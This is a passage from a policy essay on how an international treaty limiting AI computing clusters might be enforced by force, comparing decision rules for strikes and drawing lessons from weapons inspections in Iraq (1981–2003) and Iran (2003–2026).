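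Governments could try to change the law by accepting a broader right of self-defence. Every government, including those with worse evidence or other motives, would then have the right to attack a dangerous computer project. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* similarly argues that other powers will copy the precedents set by recent American uses of force.

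Consent is a better legal basis than self-defence for attacks on members of the treaty. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, allows it to intervene in a member state to stop genocide. By signing Article XII as drafted in *If Anyone Builds It*, governments would agree that a qualifying attack on them is neither aggression nor a justification for using force in response. But a government facing attack might withdraw its consent. Lawyers would also dispute whether a state can give up its right of self-defence in advance, since the UN Charter calls that right "inherent" and prevails over other treaties.

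Under the law of treaties, none of this binds a country without its consent. A non-member could therefore treat the strike as an armed attack, defend itself and ask its allies for help. If an ally had signed Article XII, its promise not to retaliate would conflict with its commitments to the alliance.

The Security Council could impose duties on outsiders, because its decisions bind every UN member. It did this in 2004, when it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Any of the five permanent members could veto a similar rule for AI, so a coalition led by the United States and China would still have to persuade Russia, Britain and France not to block it.

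### One cluster, four ways to decide

Suppose inspectors find 100,000 H100-equivalents that a treaty member never declared. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough to power such a cluster without the public grid. The government says the chips are used only to answer customers' queries, but won't let anyone examine them. After two checks, the inspectors put the chance of a forbidden training run at 69%. If there is a run, it will finish in 140 days.

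**Each state judges for itself.** Mutual sabotage and Article XII would both work this way. Suppose the inspectors circulate their report on day 0. One government combines it with its own intelligence, puts the chance of a violation at 85%, and bombs the site on day 20. Another government puts the chance at 40% and condemns the attack, but can't stop it.

Letting each state decide for itself is fast and hard to block, but it lets the least cautious government decide for everyone. If ten states could attack, and each independently had a 3% chance of wrongly deciding to hit a harmless site, the chance that at least one would attack is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%.

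**A treaty council votes.** The annotated treaty's Executive Council has 15 members, so eight votes make a majority. It meets on day 5, but only six members support a strike. The others ask for a third check, which comes back positive on day 35 and raises the estimated chance of a violation to 99%. On day 40 the council votes ten to five for a strike, with 100 days left.

If each member had a 20% chance of wrongly supporting a strike, and all judged independently, the chance of a mistaken majority would be 0.4%. In practice, members would read the same inspectors' report and often vote with their allies, so the risk would be higher. The treaty would also have to forbid attacks without a vote, or an impatient member could ignore the result.

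The council in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would begin with only the United States and China, so a vote on striking a cluster in China would presumably be tied one to one. Whatever the council's size, its vote would not count as UN Security Council authorisation, so a strike on a non-member would still need another legal basis.

**The Security Council decides.** In this scenario, the inspection agency refers the case to the Council on day 14. On day 45, eleven members vote for force, more than the nine required, but Russia vetoes the resolution because the accused government is its ally. The other states must then choose between leaving the cluster alone and attacking without legal authorisation.

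If no permanent member vetoed the resolution, it might pass, but the UN would have no forces of its own to send. Under the Charter, members were supposed to sign agreements to supply them, but *Silicon Sovereigns (2025)* notes that none exists. The council would have to authorise willing states to act, and they might later disagree about what it had authorised, as states did over Resolution 1441 on Iraq. The veto is still useful because it keeps the council from voting for war against a great power. A system without it might be fairer, but also more likely to start a nuclear war.

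**The response is automatic.** Suppose the treaty obliges named members to destroy any undeclared cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents unless its owner switches it off and opens it to inspectors within 21 days of the agency certifying the count. If the agency certifies the count on day 3 and the government still refuses access, the members strike on day 24. They don't vote first or have to establish what the chips were doing, because the undeclared cluster is itself the violation.

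A later memorandum from Baruch's delegation had the Security Council choose the response to a violation, without a veto. His plan is still often remembered as making the response automatic, and Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes it that way. Even NATO's mutual-defence clause lets each member decide what action it thinks necessary. A treaty that removed this choice would require governments to give up control over when they go to war, which American officials refused to do in 1945.

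### Certain punishment and mistaken attacks

An automatic rule makes punishment more credible because a cheating government can't persuade, bribe or frighten the people who would otherwise vote on whether to use force. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to cheat, evasion was worthwhile even against good inspectors if force followed only half of their discoveries. If an automatic rule raised that share to 95%, evasion would be worth about −20 and the government would comply.

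The same automatic rule would also make attacks on innocent governments more likely. Suppose a treaty agency screens 1,000 data centres every month and certifies a violation only when a site fails three independent checks. If each check wrongly flags 2% of compliant sites, the agency will certify about one false violation every ten years. Under an automatic rule, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within 20 years is about 85%. If officials reviewed each case and stopped nine out of ten mistaken attacks, the chance would fall to about 17%.

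A drawback of review is that the officials conducting it may lose their nerve over a genuine violation. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement (2026)* claims that automatic consequences work better than discretionary ones, citing nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls. But the penalties it discusses include sanctions and loss of funding. Unlike an air strike, a loss of funding can be reversed if a laboratory was wrongly punished.

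A treaty could therefore make the reversible penalties automatic and require a vote for force. Certifying a violation might stop all chip deliveries to the violator the same day, while the council considered the evidence for a strike. A treaty could also let a penalty take effect unless a majority votes to stop it, somewhat like the sanctions "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If that rule applied to bombing, opponents of an attack would need a majority to prevent it, and a divided council would go to war by default.

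### What caution costs

Graded responses would begin with penalties that do limited harm if the finding is wrong. They may deter better than a threat of bombing, because governments are more likely to carry them out. For example, a 90% chance of losing 20 units of value is the same expected loss as a 30% chance of losing 60. But mild penalties leave the chips running, and a government that knows the sequence can work out how long it can cheat before it is bombed.

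Cyber sabotage could be a middle step before military force. The Lieber Institute article argues that most cyber operations fall below the legal threshold for force, though some of these would still be unlawful coercion. A treaty would make sabotage easier to justify when the target is a member, because international law allows a state to answer a breach with proportionate measures that would otherwise be illegal, as long as they do not involve force.

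*Notice periods* give an innocent government time to open the site and people there time to leave, but a guilty government could use the time to move chips and copy its unfinished model. In the earlier example, inspectors catch 90% of violations and force follows 90% of those discoveries. If notice cut the chance that a strike stops the project from 80% to 40%, evasion would be worth 19 to the government, just below the 20 from complying. If evacuation also reduced the government's losses from 60 to 50, evasion would be worth 27 and deterrence would fail. Shutting the cluster down under inspectors' supervision during the notice period would avoid much of this problem, but a government determined to cheat would refuse.

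*Separating inspectors from national intelligence* would make it safer for a government to let them in. The inspectors would work only for the agency and report whether a site complied, without giving its floor plans to any country's air force. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would instead receive everything the inspectors collect. Separation would weaken deterrence somewhat, since an attacker with poorer maps is more likely to miss. Intelligence services could still pass tips to the inspectors, and the agency could keep the plans sealed until it certified a violation. The inspected government would then know that an attack might be close once the agency released the plans.

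*Limits on where forces are based* seem to have smaller drawbacks. Bombers kept 3,000 kilometres away need more than three hours to arrive. That delay would hardly matter to a coalition trying to stop a training run that lasts months, because nobody can relocate 100,000 chips that quickly. It would matter much more in a surprise attack on missiles or command posts, which can fire or move within hours. Air defences would have more time to prepare, so the strike would be somewhat less likely to succeed. The limits would also reassure a rival less if the coalition had long-range missiles or could sabotage the site remotely.

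*Crisis hotlines* barely weaken deterrence unless the other side uses them to stall. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In the example of the undeclared cluster, a call could establish within hours that the chips belonged to a company that had missed a filing date. A government that was cheating could give the same explanation and promise documents by the next week. The coalition could set a deadline for proof, but Carla Freeman expects Chinese leaders to take days before anyone answers, so the deadline would have to allow for that delay.

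## Iraq, 1981 to 2003

Iraq is the fullest historical example of arms inspections backed by force. Between 1981 and 2003, other countries bombed its weapons sites, imposed sanctions, sent inspectors, threatened war when Iraq obstructed them, and finally invaded. Historians can also study Iraq's side, because Saddam Hussein recorded many meetings with his advisers and American forces captured the recordings in 2003.

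### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Israel attacked because it expected Saddam to use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted IAEA inspections of the reactor, and inspectors had not found a violation.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), argues that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of the reactor's potential output ranged from about 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (Israel). Iraq would also have had to divert the plutonium in front of French technicians who worked there daily. Producing enough for one bomb would have required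 some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, and so much extra fuel that France would probably have noticed and stopped supplying it. Critics replied that Iraq could have used war as a pretext to keep inspectors out or black out the cameras. Iraq did exclude IAEA inspectors for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980.

After the Israeli raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Jafar's teams worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. Israeli intelligence began to hear about the enrichment programme only in 1989, according to Pauly's chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025).

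In the best defence of the raid, Jeremy Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved so difficult that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraq had not solved several other problems by then, such as making the explosive lenses that set off a bomb, so it would have had no bomb even with the reactor.

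Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) finds that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Saddam was already interested in nuclear weapons, having told his scientists to explore them in 1979, but the raid seems to have made the work much more urgent.

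The raid therefore replaced a reactor that inspectors could watch with sites they did not know about.

### What threats achieved after the Gulf War

Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition drove his army out early the next year and bombed the nuclear sites it knew about. UN Security Council Resolution 687 then required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would find and destroy the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, and the IAEA would handle the nuclear programme. Sanctions would stay until Iraq had disarmed, and a serious breach could end the ceasefire.

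Saddam first reacted by restarting work on centrifuges for enriching uranium. According to Pauly, the threat of renewed war changed his mind, and he ordered officials to destroy the forbidden weapons and hide the evidence that they had existed. He then let inspectors in but obstructed them for the next seven years. The table lists some of the main confrontations, mostly from UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

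| Date | What Iraq did | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1991 | Trapped inspectors in a car park for four days over nuclear documents | Security Council threatened enforcement | Inspectors left with the documents |
| July 1992 | Kept inspectors out of the Agriculture Ministry | Council declared a material breach | Inspectors got in, but files had probably gone |
| January 1993 | Barred UNSCOM's aircraft | American, British and French air raids | Flights resumed |
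| October 1994 | Threatened to end cooperation and moved troops towards Kuwait | United States sent troops | Iraq pulled back and resumed cooperation |
| November 1997 | Expelled American inspectors | Travel ban on officials, Russian mediation | Inspectors returned after eight days |
| Early 1998 | Closed eight presidential sites | UN Secretary-General negotiated while American and British forces gathered | Inspectors visited all eight, but Iraq stopped inspections in August |

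Threats of force often got inspectors into a particular site, but Iraq usually had time to remove or destroy evidence first. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside one site filmed people burning documents and dumping the ash into a river. Each concession also failed to make the next inspection easier. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that the UN Security Council responded less vigorously to each new challenge than to the last.

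The inspectors' more lasting achievement was destroying weapons. UNSCOM (1998) reported that by March 1998 it had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory. It had also uncovered an offensive biological programme and work on the nerve agent VX, both of which Iraq had concealed.

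Force only partly explains Iraq's concessions to inspectors. Iraq also badly wanted an end to sanctions, because before the Gulf War it had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. It admitted its offensive biological weapons programme in July 1995 because UNSCOM had assembled evidence it could no longer deny. No air strike had preceded the admission.

### The cheater's dilemma

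In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had failed to declare. It had declared 48 operational missiles and concealed 85, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), and it had declared none of its biological weapons. Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its weapons under international supervision, so destroying them unsupervised was also a violation. Officials also destroyed many of the records that could have confirmed the destruction.

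After Iraq admitted in March 1992 that it had secretly destroyed weapons, UNSCOM had to check whether this was true. Inspectors could accept that Iraq had blown up about 13,660 munitions because they found remains and documents, though the explosions made an exact count impossible. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they could not account for another 15,900 empty munitions that Iraq said it had melted down. Melted munitions are hard to distinguish from ones that were hidden or never existed, because the evidence is much the same.

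*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how Iraq risked prolonging sanctions whether it admitted more about its past weapons or kept denying them. Admissions would make other governments trust it less and be less willing to lift sanctions, while the gaps left by denial would also keep the sanctions in place.

One set of Iraqi missile records would have helped prove that the country had used up or destroyed its Scud propellant, but the records also showed that it had secretly made an ingredient of that propellant before 1991. Saddam hid the records, which concealed evidence of disarmament as well as of the earlier offence.

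A calculation with invented numbers shows why honesty could backfire. Suppose foreign officials think there is a 30% chance that a government still has forbidden weapons. The government then admits that it lied for years about a programme it has since destroyed. If officials expect such a record of lying from 90% of governments that still have weapons and 30% of those that have disarmed, their estimate rises to

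$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.56.$$

The confession is true, yet it nearly doubles the suspicion.

In August 1995, Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence. Iraqi officials did not know how much he would reveal, so they packed boxes of hidden documents into a henhouse on his chicken farm, led inspectors to it and blamed him for the concealment. In a 2004 review quoted by Pauly, the CIA judged that this was a genuine attempt to disclose the programmes and that major concealment had ended in 1995. But the documents revealed more extensive biological weapons work than the UN had suspected, and Western governments concluded at the time that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

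Saddam's officials made the problem worse. Braut-Hegghammer stresses that he struggled to control them, and that they feared his anger if they disclosed too much, even when they had permission to disclose it. An inspector who met a frightened or obstructive official could not easily tell whether the official was acting on Saddam's orders.

Pauly accepts this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraq. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said her government disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In an example of the assurance dilemma, Iraq's leaders had by then largely concluded that disclosure would not help them, and Albright's speech gave them good reason to think so.

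Technical tests could not settle the matter either. In 1998 a laboratory found traces of VX breakdown products on fragments of missile warheads, but Iraq disputed the finding. Three laboratories then tested other fragments, and one found a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent, though not necessarily VX, according to a UN (2005) paper on lessons from the inspections.

An AI treaty could avoid some of this by making sure nobody destroys chips without witnesses. MIRI's draft, which counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, would give governments a strong reason to wait for the inspectors. It would help less with chips a government had hidden before signing.

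### Inspectors and intelligence agencies

UNSCOM relied heavily on intelligence from governments, especially the United States. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had also obtained information through UNSCOM. The Clinton administration admitted part of this, confirming that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages from Saddam's security services, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The *Washington Post* reported that American officials passed UNSCOM the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

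*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials called the extra information a by-product of the search for weapons. The same security services guarded both the weapons secrets and Saddam, so anyone listening to them for information about the weapons would also hear about him. The officials denied that the United States and UNSCOM had worked together to spy on those services as part of an effort to overthrow Saddam.

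Other claims remained allegations. Sources in the UN Secretary-General's office told reporters that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment in 1996 to listen to Iraqi military commanders. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this would have been more serious because the operation had nothing to do with forbidden weapons and UNSCOM did not know about it. The White House would not comment on the details, but a spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

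Even the admitted eavesdropping illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detection and exposure. UNSCOM needed to listen to Iraq's security services because they were hiding weapons documents, but a government that wanted to kill or overthrow Saddam would have wanted the same recordings. Iraq had complained of spying for years, and foreign governments could dismiss the complaints as an excuse for obstruction until some of them turned out to be true.

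### What Desert Fox cost

By 1998 Saddam was telling his advisers that Iraq would face sanctions with or without inspectors. Iraq banned inspections in August and stopped the monitoring of known sites at the end of October. Also in October, the US Congress made overthrowing his government official American policy.

On 14 November 1998, under threat of air strikes, Iraq promised full cooperation, and President Clinton called off warplanes that were ready to attack. A month later the head of UNSCOM, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had broken its promise. Butler withdrew the inspectors on 16 December, and the United States and Britain began bombing that day.

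Clinton said in *Remarks of the President on Iraq* (White House, 1998) that the operation, called Desert Fox, followed a 70-hour plan and that its targets included Iraq's weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours. The British government's Iraq Inquiry later noted that the United States and Britain sought no new authorisation from the Security Council, and that other members did not accept their claim that earlier resolutions gave them enough authority.

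Iraq's ambassador told the Council that Butler had used five incidents out of 300 inspections as proof that Iraq was not cooperating, and had withdrawn his staff to clear the way for an attack. UNSCOM's defenders could answer that a few blocked sites matter a great deal if they hold the weapons. But because the inspectors had left just before the bombing, any later withdrawal would look like a warning of attack.

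Desert Fox damaged some military sites but did not bring the inspectors back. Iraq said it would discuss letting monitors return only after sanctions had ended. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, later called the operation "a limited success" and admitted to a general feeling that Saddam had got away with it again. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) concluded that the strikes had killed UNSCOM. This slightly overstates their effect, since Iraq had already stopped inspections once that year, but the strikes did end the limited access that the November threat had restored.

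A UN panel reported in March 1999 that inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's forbidden programmes, though important gaps remained, especially on biological weapons. It recommended more intrusive monitoring and that UN employees do the work where possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained, and Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors for almost three years.

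With no inspectors in Iraq during those years, other governments had to guess what weapons it had. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that it had chemical and biological weapons. Inspections might not have persuaded them otherwise, but would have been the best chance of checking.

### The inspectors return

In 2002 President George W. Bush threatened to overthrow Saddam and began sending troops to the region. That November the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which demanded that inspectors get immediate, unrestricted access to any site and private interviews with anyone they chose. Iraq accepted, and inspections resumed on 27 November.

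UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months, by its own count. It found no stockpiles, but it did find missiles that could fly about 30 kilometres beyond the legal limit, and it had begun destroying them when it left. The IAEA, inspecting separately, reported in early March that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, remembered Iraqi officials searching almost frantically for evidence to give him.

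This was the most successful use of threats in the period, and Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted the inspectors. But Iraq no longer had weapons to hand over as proof of good faith, and it still faced the old dilemma. Braut-Hegghammer argues that in 2002 and 2003 any new admission of past deception would have strengthened the case for war.

The threat that restored access also shortened the time for inspections. Early in 2003 the Pentagon warned that troops could not stay ready to fight through the summer heat, so it preferred to invade in the spring. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told Bush that he had to follow through on his threat. Fearon's account of leaders who tie their own hands fits this reasoning well, except that the coalition was bound by its threat even though inspectors had found nothing that would justify a war. The inspectors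 left in mid-March, and the invasion began on 20 March.

Scholars disagree about whether inspections could have prevented the 2003 invasion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared that Iraq's weapons might reach terrorists and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the first group is right, a few more months of inspections that found no weapons might have prevented the invasion, but if the second is right, probably nothing the inspectors reported would have. Bush's final ultimatum required Saddam to leave the country, but Pauly reports that Bush privately intended to invade even if Saddam left.

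### What investigators found after the war

The Iraq Survey Group, a largely American team of more than a thousand people, searched the country after the invasion. Charles Duelfer, Butler's former deputy at UNSCOM, wrote its main report in 2004. The group found only scattered chemical munitions from before 1991. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile the same year, and abandoned its biological weapons programme by about 1996.

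The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended. Supporters of armed backing can fairly say that pressure kept him disarmed for twelve years. They would also have to accept that lifting sanctions, which might have persuaded him to cooperate fully, carried a real risk. Long-term monitoring, which Iraq had accepted in 1993 hoping for early sanctions relief, was meant to reduce that risk.

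The group thought Saddam had stayed vague partly to keep Iran afraid of him. Pauly found no new evidence of this motive in the captured records and thinks fear of American punishment better explains the concealment.

By 2003 many Iraqis no longer believed that the inspections were about weapons. When a former American inspector questioned captured Iraqi scientists about old gaps in their accounts, they were surprised that he still wanted answers, because they had assumed the questions were a pretext.

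## Iran, 2003 to 2026

Unlike Iraq in 2003, Iran had a stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and inspectors were still measuring it when Israel and the United States began bombing in June 2025. MIRI's drafters cite those air strikes as a precedent for enforcing limits on AI. Critics can answer that inspectors have not known the uranium's location since the strikes began.

### Why Iran stopped in 2003

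In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. During 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, and in September the IAEA's board gave Iran until the end of October to explain its nuclear activities. On 21 October Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access beyond a country's declared sites.

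Iran also wound down work it had never admitted. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2025) linked three undeclared sites to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in autumn 2003.

The 2007 assessment attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny after the exposure of Iran's secret work. The timing also suggests fear of invasion. President Bush had named Iran with Iraq and North Korea in his "axis of evil", and in April 2003 American troops took Baghdad after three weeks of fighting. But the invasion also removed Saddam Hussein, who had attacked Iran with chemical weapons and was one of its main reasons for wanting a bomb. The date of the halt therefore can't show whether fear of an American attack or the removal of Saddam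 mattered more.

Later events are only weak evidence of whether fear of invasion led Iran to halt its organised weapons programme in 2003. Iran resumed uranium conversion in August 2005 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, when an insurgency was tying down American troops in Iraq. It may have done so because its fear had faded, or because the European talks had failed and Iran had elected a more confrontational president. American intelligence agencies saw no restart of the weapons programme, even after an invasion had become unlikely. Fear probably contributed to the halt, but the inspectors' findings also gave Iran something specific to answer for, and the Europeans offered a way out.

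### The agreement of 2015

Sanctions and years of negotiation led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and run about 5,000 enrichment centrifuges. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

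Inspectors gained unusual rights. Iran resumed applying the Additional Protocol and agreed to let the IAEA monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mills for 25. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle the matter. A commission of the eight parties then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more days to comply. Five votes were enough for a decision, so the Western members could overrule Iran, Russia and China. The longest permitted delay was 24 days, which was too short to clean up a large enrichment hall but perhaps long enough to remove a few machines.

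The JCPOA's drafters kept the Security Council veto, which Baruch had wanted to abolish, but reversed its effect through the "snapback". If a party complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

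The agreement contained no threat of force, but American presidents continued to say that they might use force. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

### Losing sight of the programme

Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded the cap on its uranium stock in July 2019. In November 2020 gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led the old weapons programme, and parliament responded with a law to expand enrichment and restrict inspections. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the JCPOA's extra monitoring in February 2021. Two months later an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching to 60%.

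Saboteurs hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj that June. Iran suggested that the saboteurs might have used the IAEA's surveillance cameras, an idea that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called absurd. Iran kept inspectors out of the workshop for months. According to Crisis Group, Grossi told his board that this was "seriously affecting" the agency's ability to reconstruct what had happened there. Covert sabotage of the kind MAIM relies on slowed the centrifuges for a while, but Iran responded by enriching uranium to higher levels and giving inspectors less access.

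Inspectors continued to visit the main plants. In November 2024 Grossi told the IAEA board that Natanz and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, were under regular inspection (IAEA, 2024). So the agency knew fairly well how much enriched uranium Iran had, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

### Twelve days in June

The IAEA estimates in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% by June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Natural uranium has about 140 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 60% has only about two for every three atoms of uranium-235, so nearly all the work of reaching weapons grade is done. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's rough threshold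 of 25 kilograms each.

On 12 June the IAEA's board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its inspection agreement (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). The breach was Iran's failure to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The board did not say that Iran was building a bomb, and its resolution did not authorise force. Grossi said a few days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon.

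Iran replied the same day, saying it had ordered a new enrichment plant, according to Iran International. It also declared a plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day Israel started bombing, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Iran and the United States had been due to hold another round of talks two days later. American aircraft and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the war ended on 24 June.

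Iranian officials accused Grossi of enabling the attack. His report and the board's vote helped Israel defend the attack in public. But the vote probably did not cause it, because the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024.

Estimates of the damage varied widely that summer.

| Who gave the estimate | What they said |
|---|---|
| President Trump | The strikes had completely destroyed the enrichment sites |
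| Leaked early report, US Defense Intelligence Agency | A delay of a few months |
| Director of the CIA | Key sites would take years to rebuild |
| Pentagon, in July | A delay of one to two years |
| Grossi | Some enrichment could resume within months |

These people were partly answering different questions. Rebuilding three large plants could take years, but making one bomb from uranium already enriched to 60% needs far fewer machines.

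Inspectors had lost track of the uranium itself. On the first day of the bombing, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any uranium it moved, the IAEA reported in September 2025. Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. Grossi said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan, and the agency has estimated that more than 200 kilograms is at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

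### Sanctions and a second attack

The inspectors stopped work when the bombing began, and the agency withdrew them by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In August Iran offered to consider inspections of undamaged sites one request at a time. It would send a report on the bombed sites, then negotiate what came next.

Meanwhile, on 28 August, Britain, France and Germany began the 30-day snapback process, which was due to expire as an option in October. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement on inspections in Cairo on 9 September, but immediately disagreed about what it meant. Grossi said it covered every facility, while Iran said it "does not create access", according to Dawn's *IAEA, Iran differ on ‘access’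 under new agreement* (2025). A resolution to keep the sanctions suspended won only four votes in the Security Council and failed without a veto. The sanctions returned at the end of September, although Russia and China disputed their legality.

The mechanism had worked as designed, but it did not restore access to the bombed sites. On 19 November, Grossi told the board in another statement that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites that autumn (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November, the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

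Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic around the Isfahan tunnels, and the IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran had already told the agency that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first strikes. The attacks also damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz, and inspectors stopped work for a second time.

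A memorandum to end the war, signed in June, briefly raised hopes that inspections would resume. Grossi said they would go ahead and he was working out the details, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action there, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

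### What inspectors can see now

Access has shrunk in steps, with one long recovery under the JCPOA.

| Period | What inspectors could reach |
|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Declared sites, with wider access under the Additional Protocol |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Mainly declared sites |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Wider access again, plus centrifuge workshops and uranium mills |
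| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared sites, including the enrichment plants, but no centrifuge workshops |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Bushehr, and later many other undamaged sites |
| Since 28 February 2026 | Bushehr only |

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The IAEA lists 13 of them as unaffected by the strikes of June 2025, including three at Bushehr, a power station that runs on Russian fuel and was never the main worry. Most of the sites that inspectors cannot visit were therefore not hit in that war. A coalition that bombed one data centre might likewise lose track of how many chips are in all the others.

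The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but has not checked Iran's for almost 18 months. It has never inspected the new plant at Isfahan, and does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

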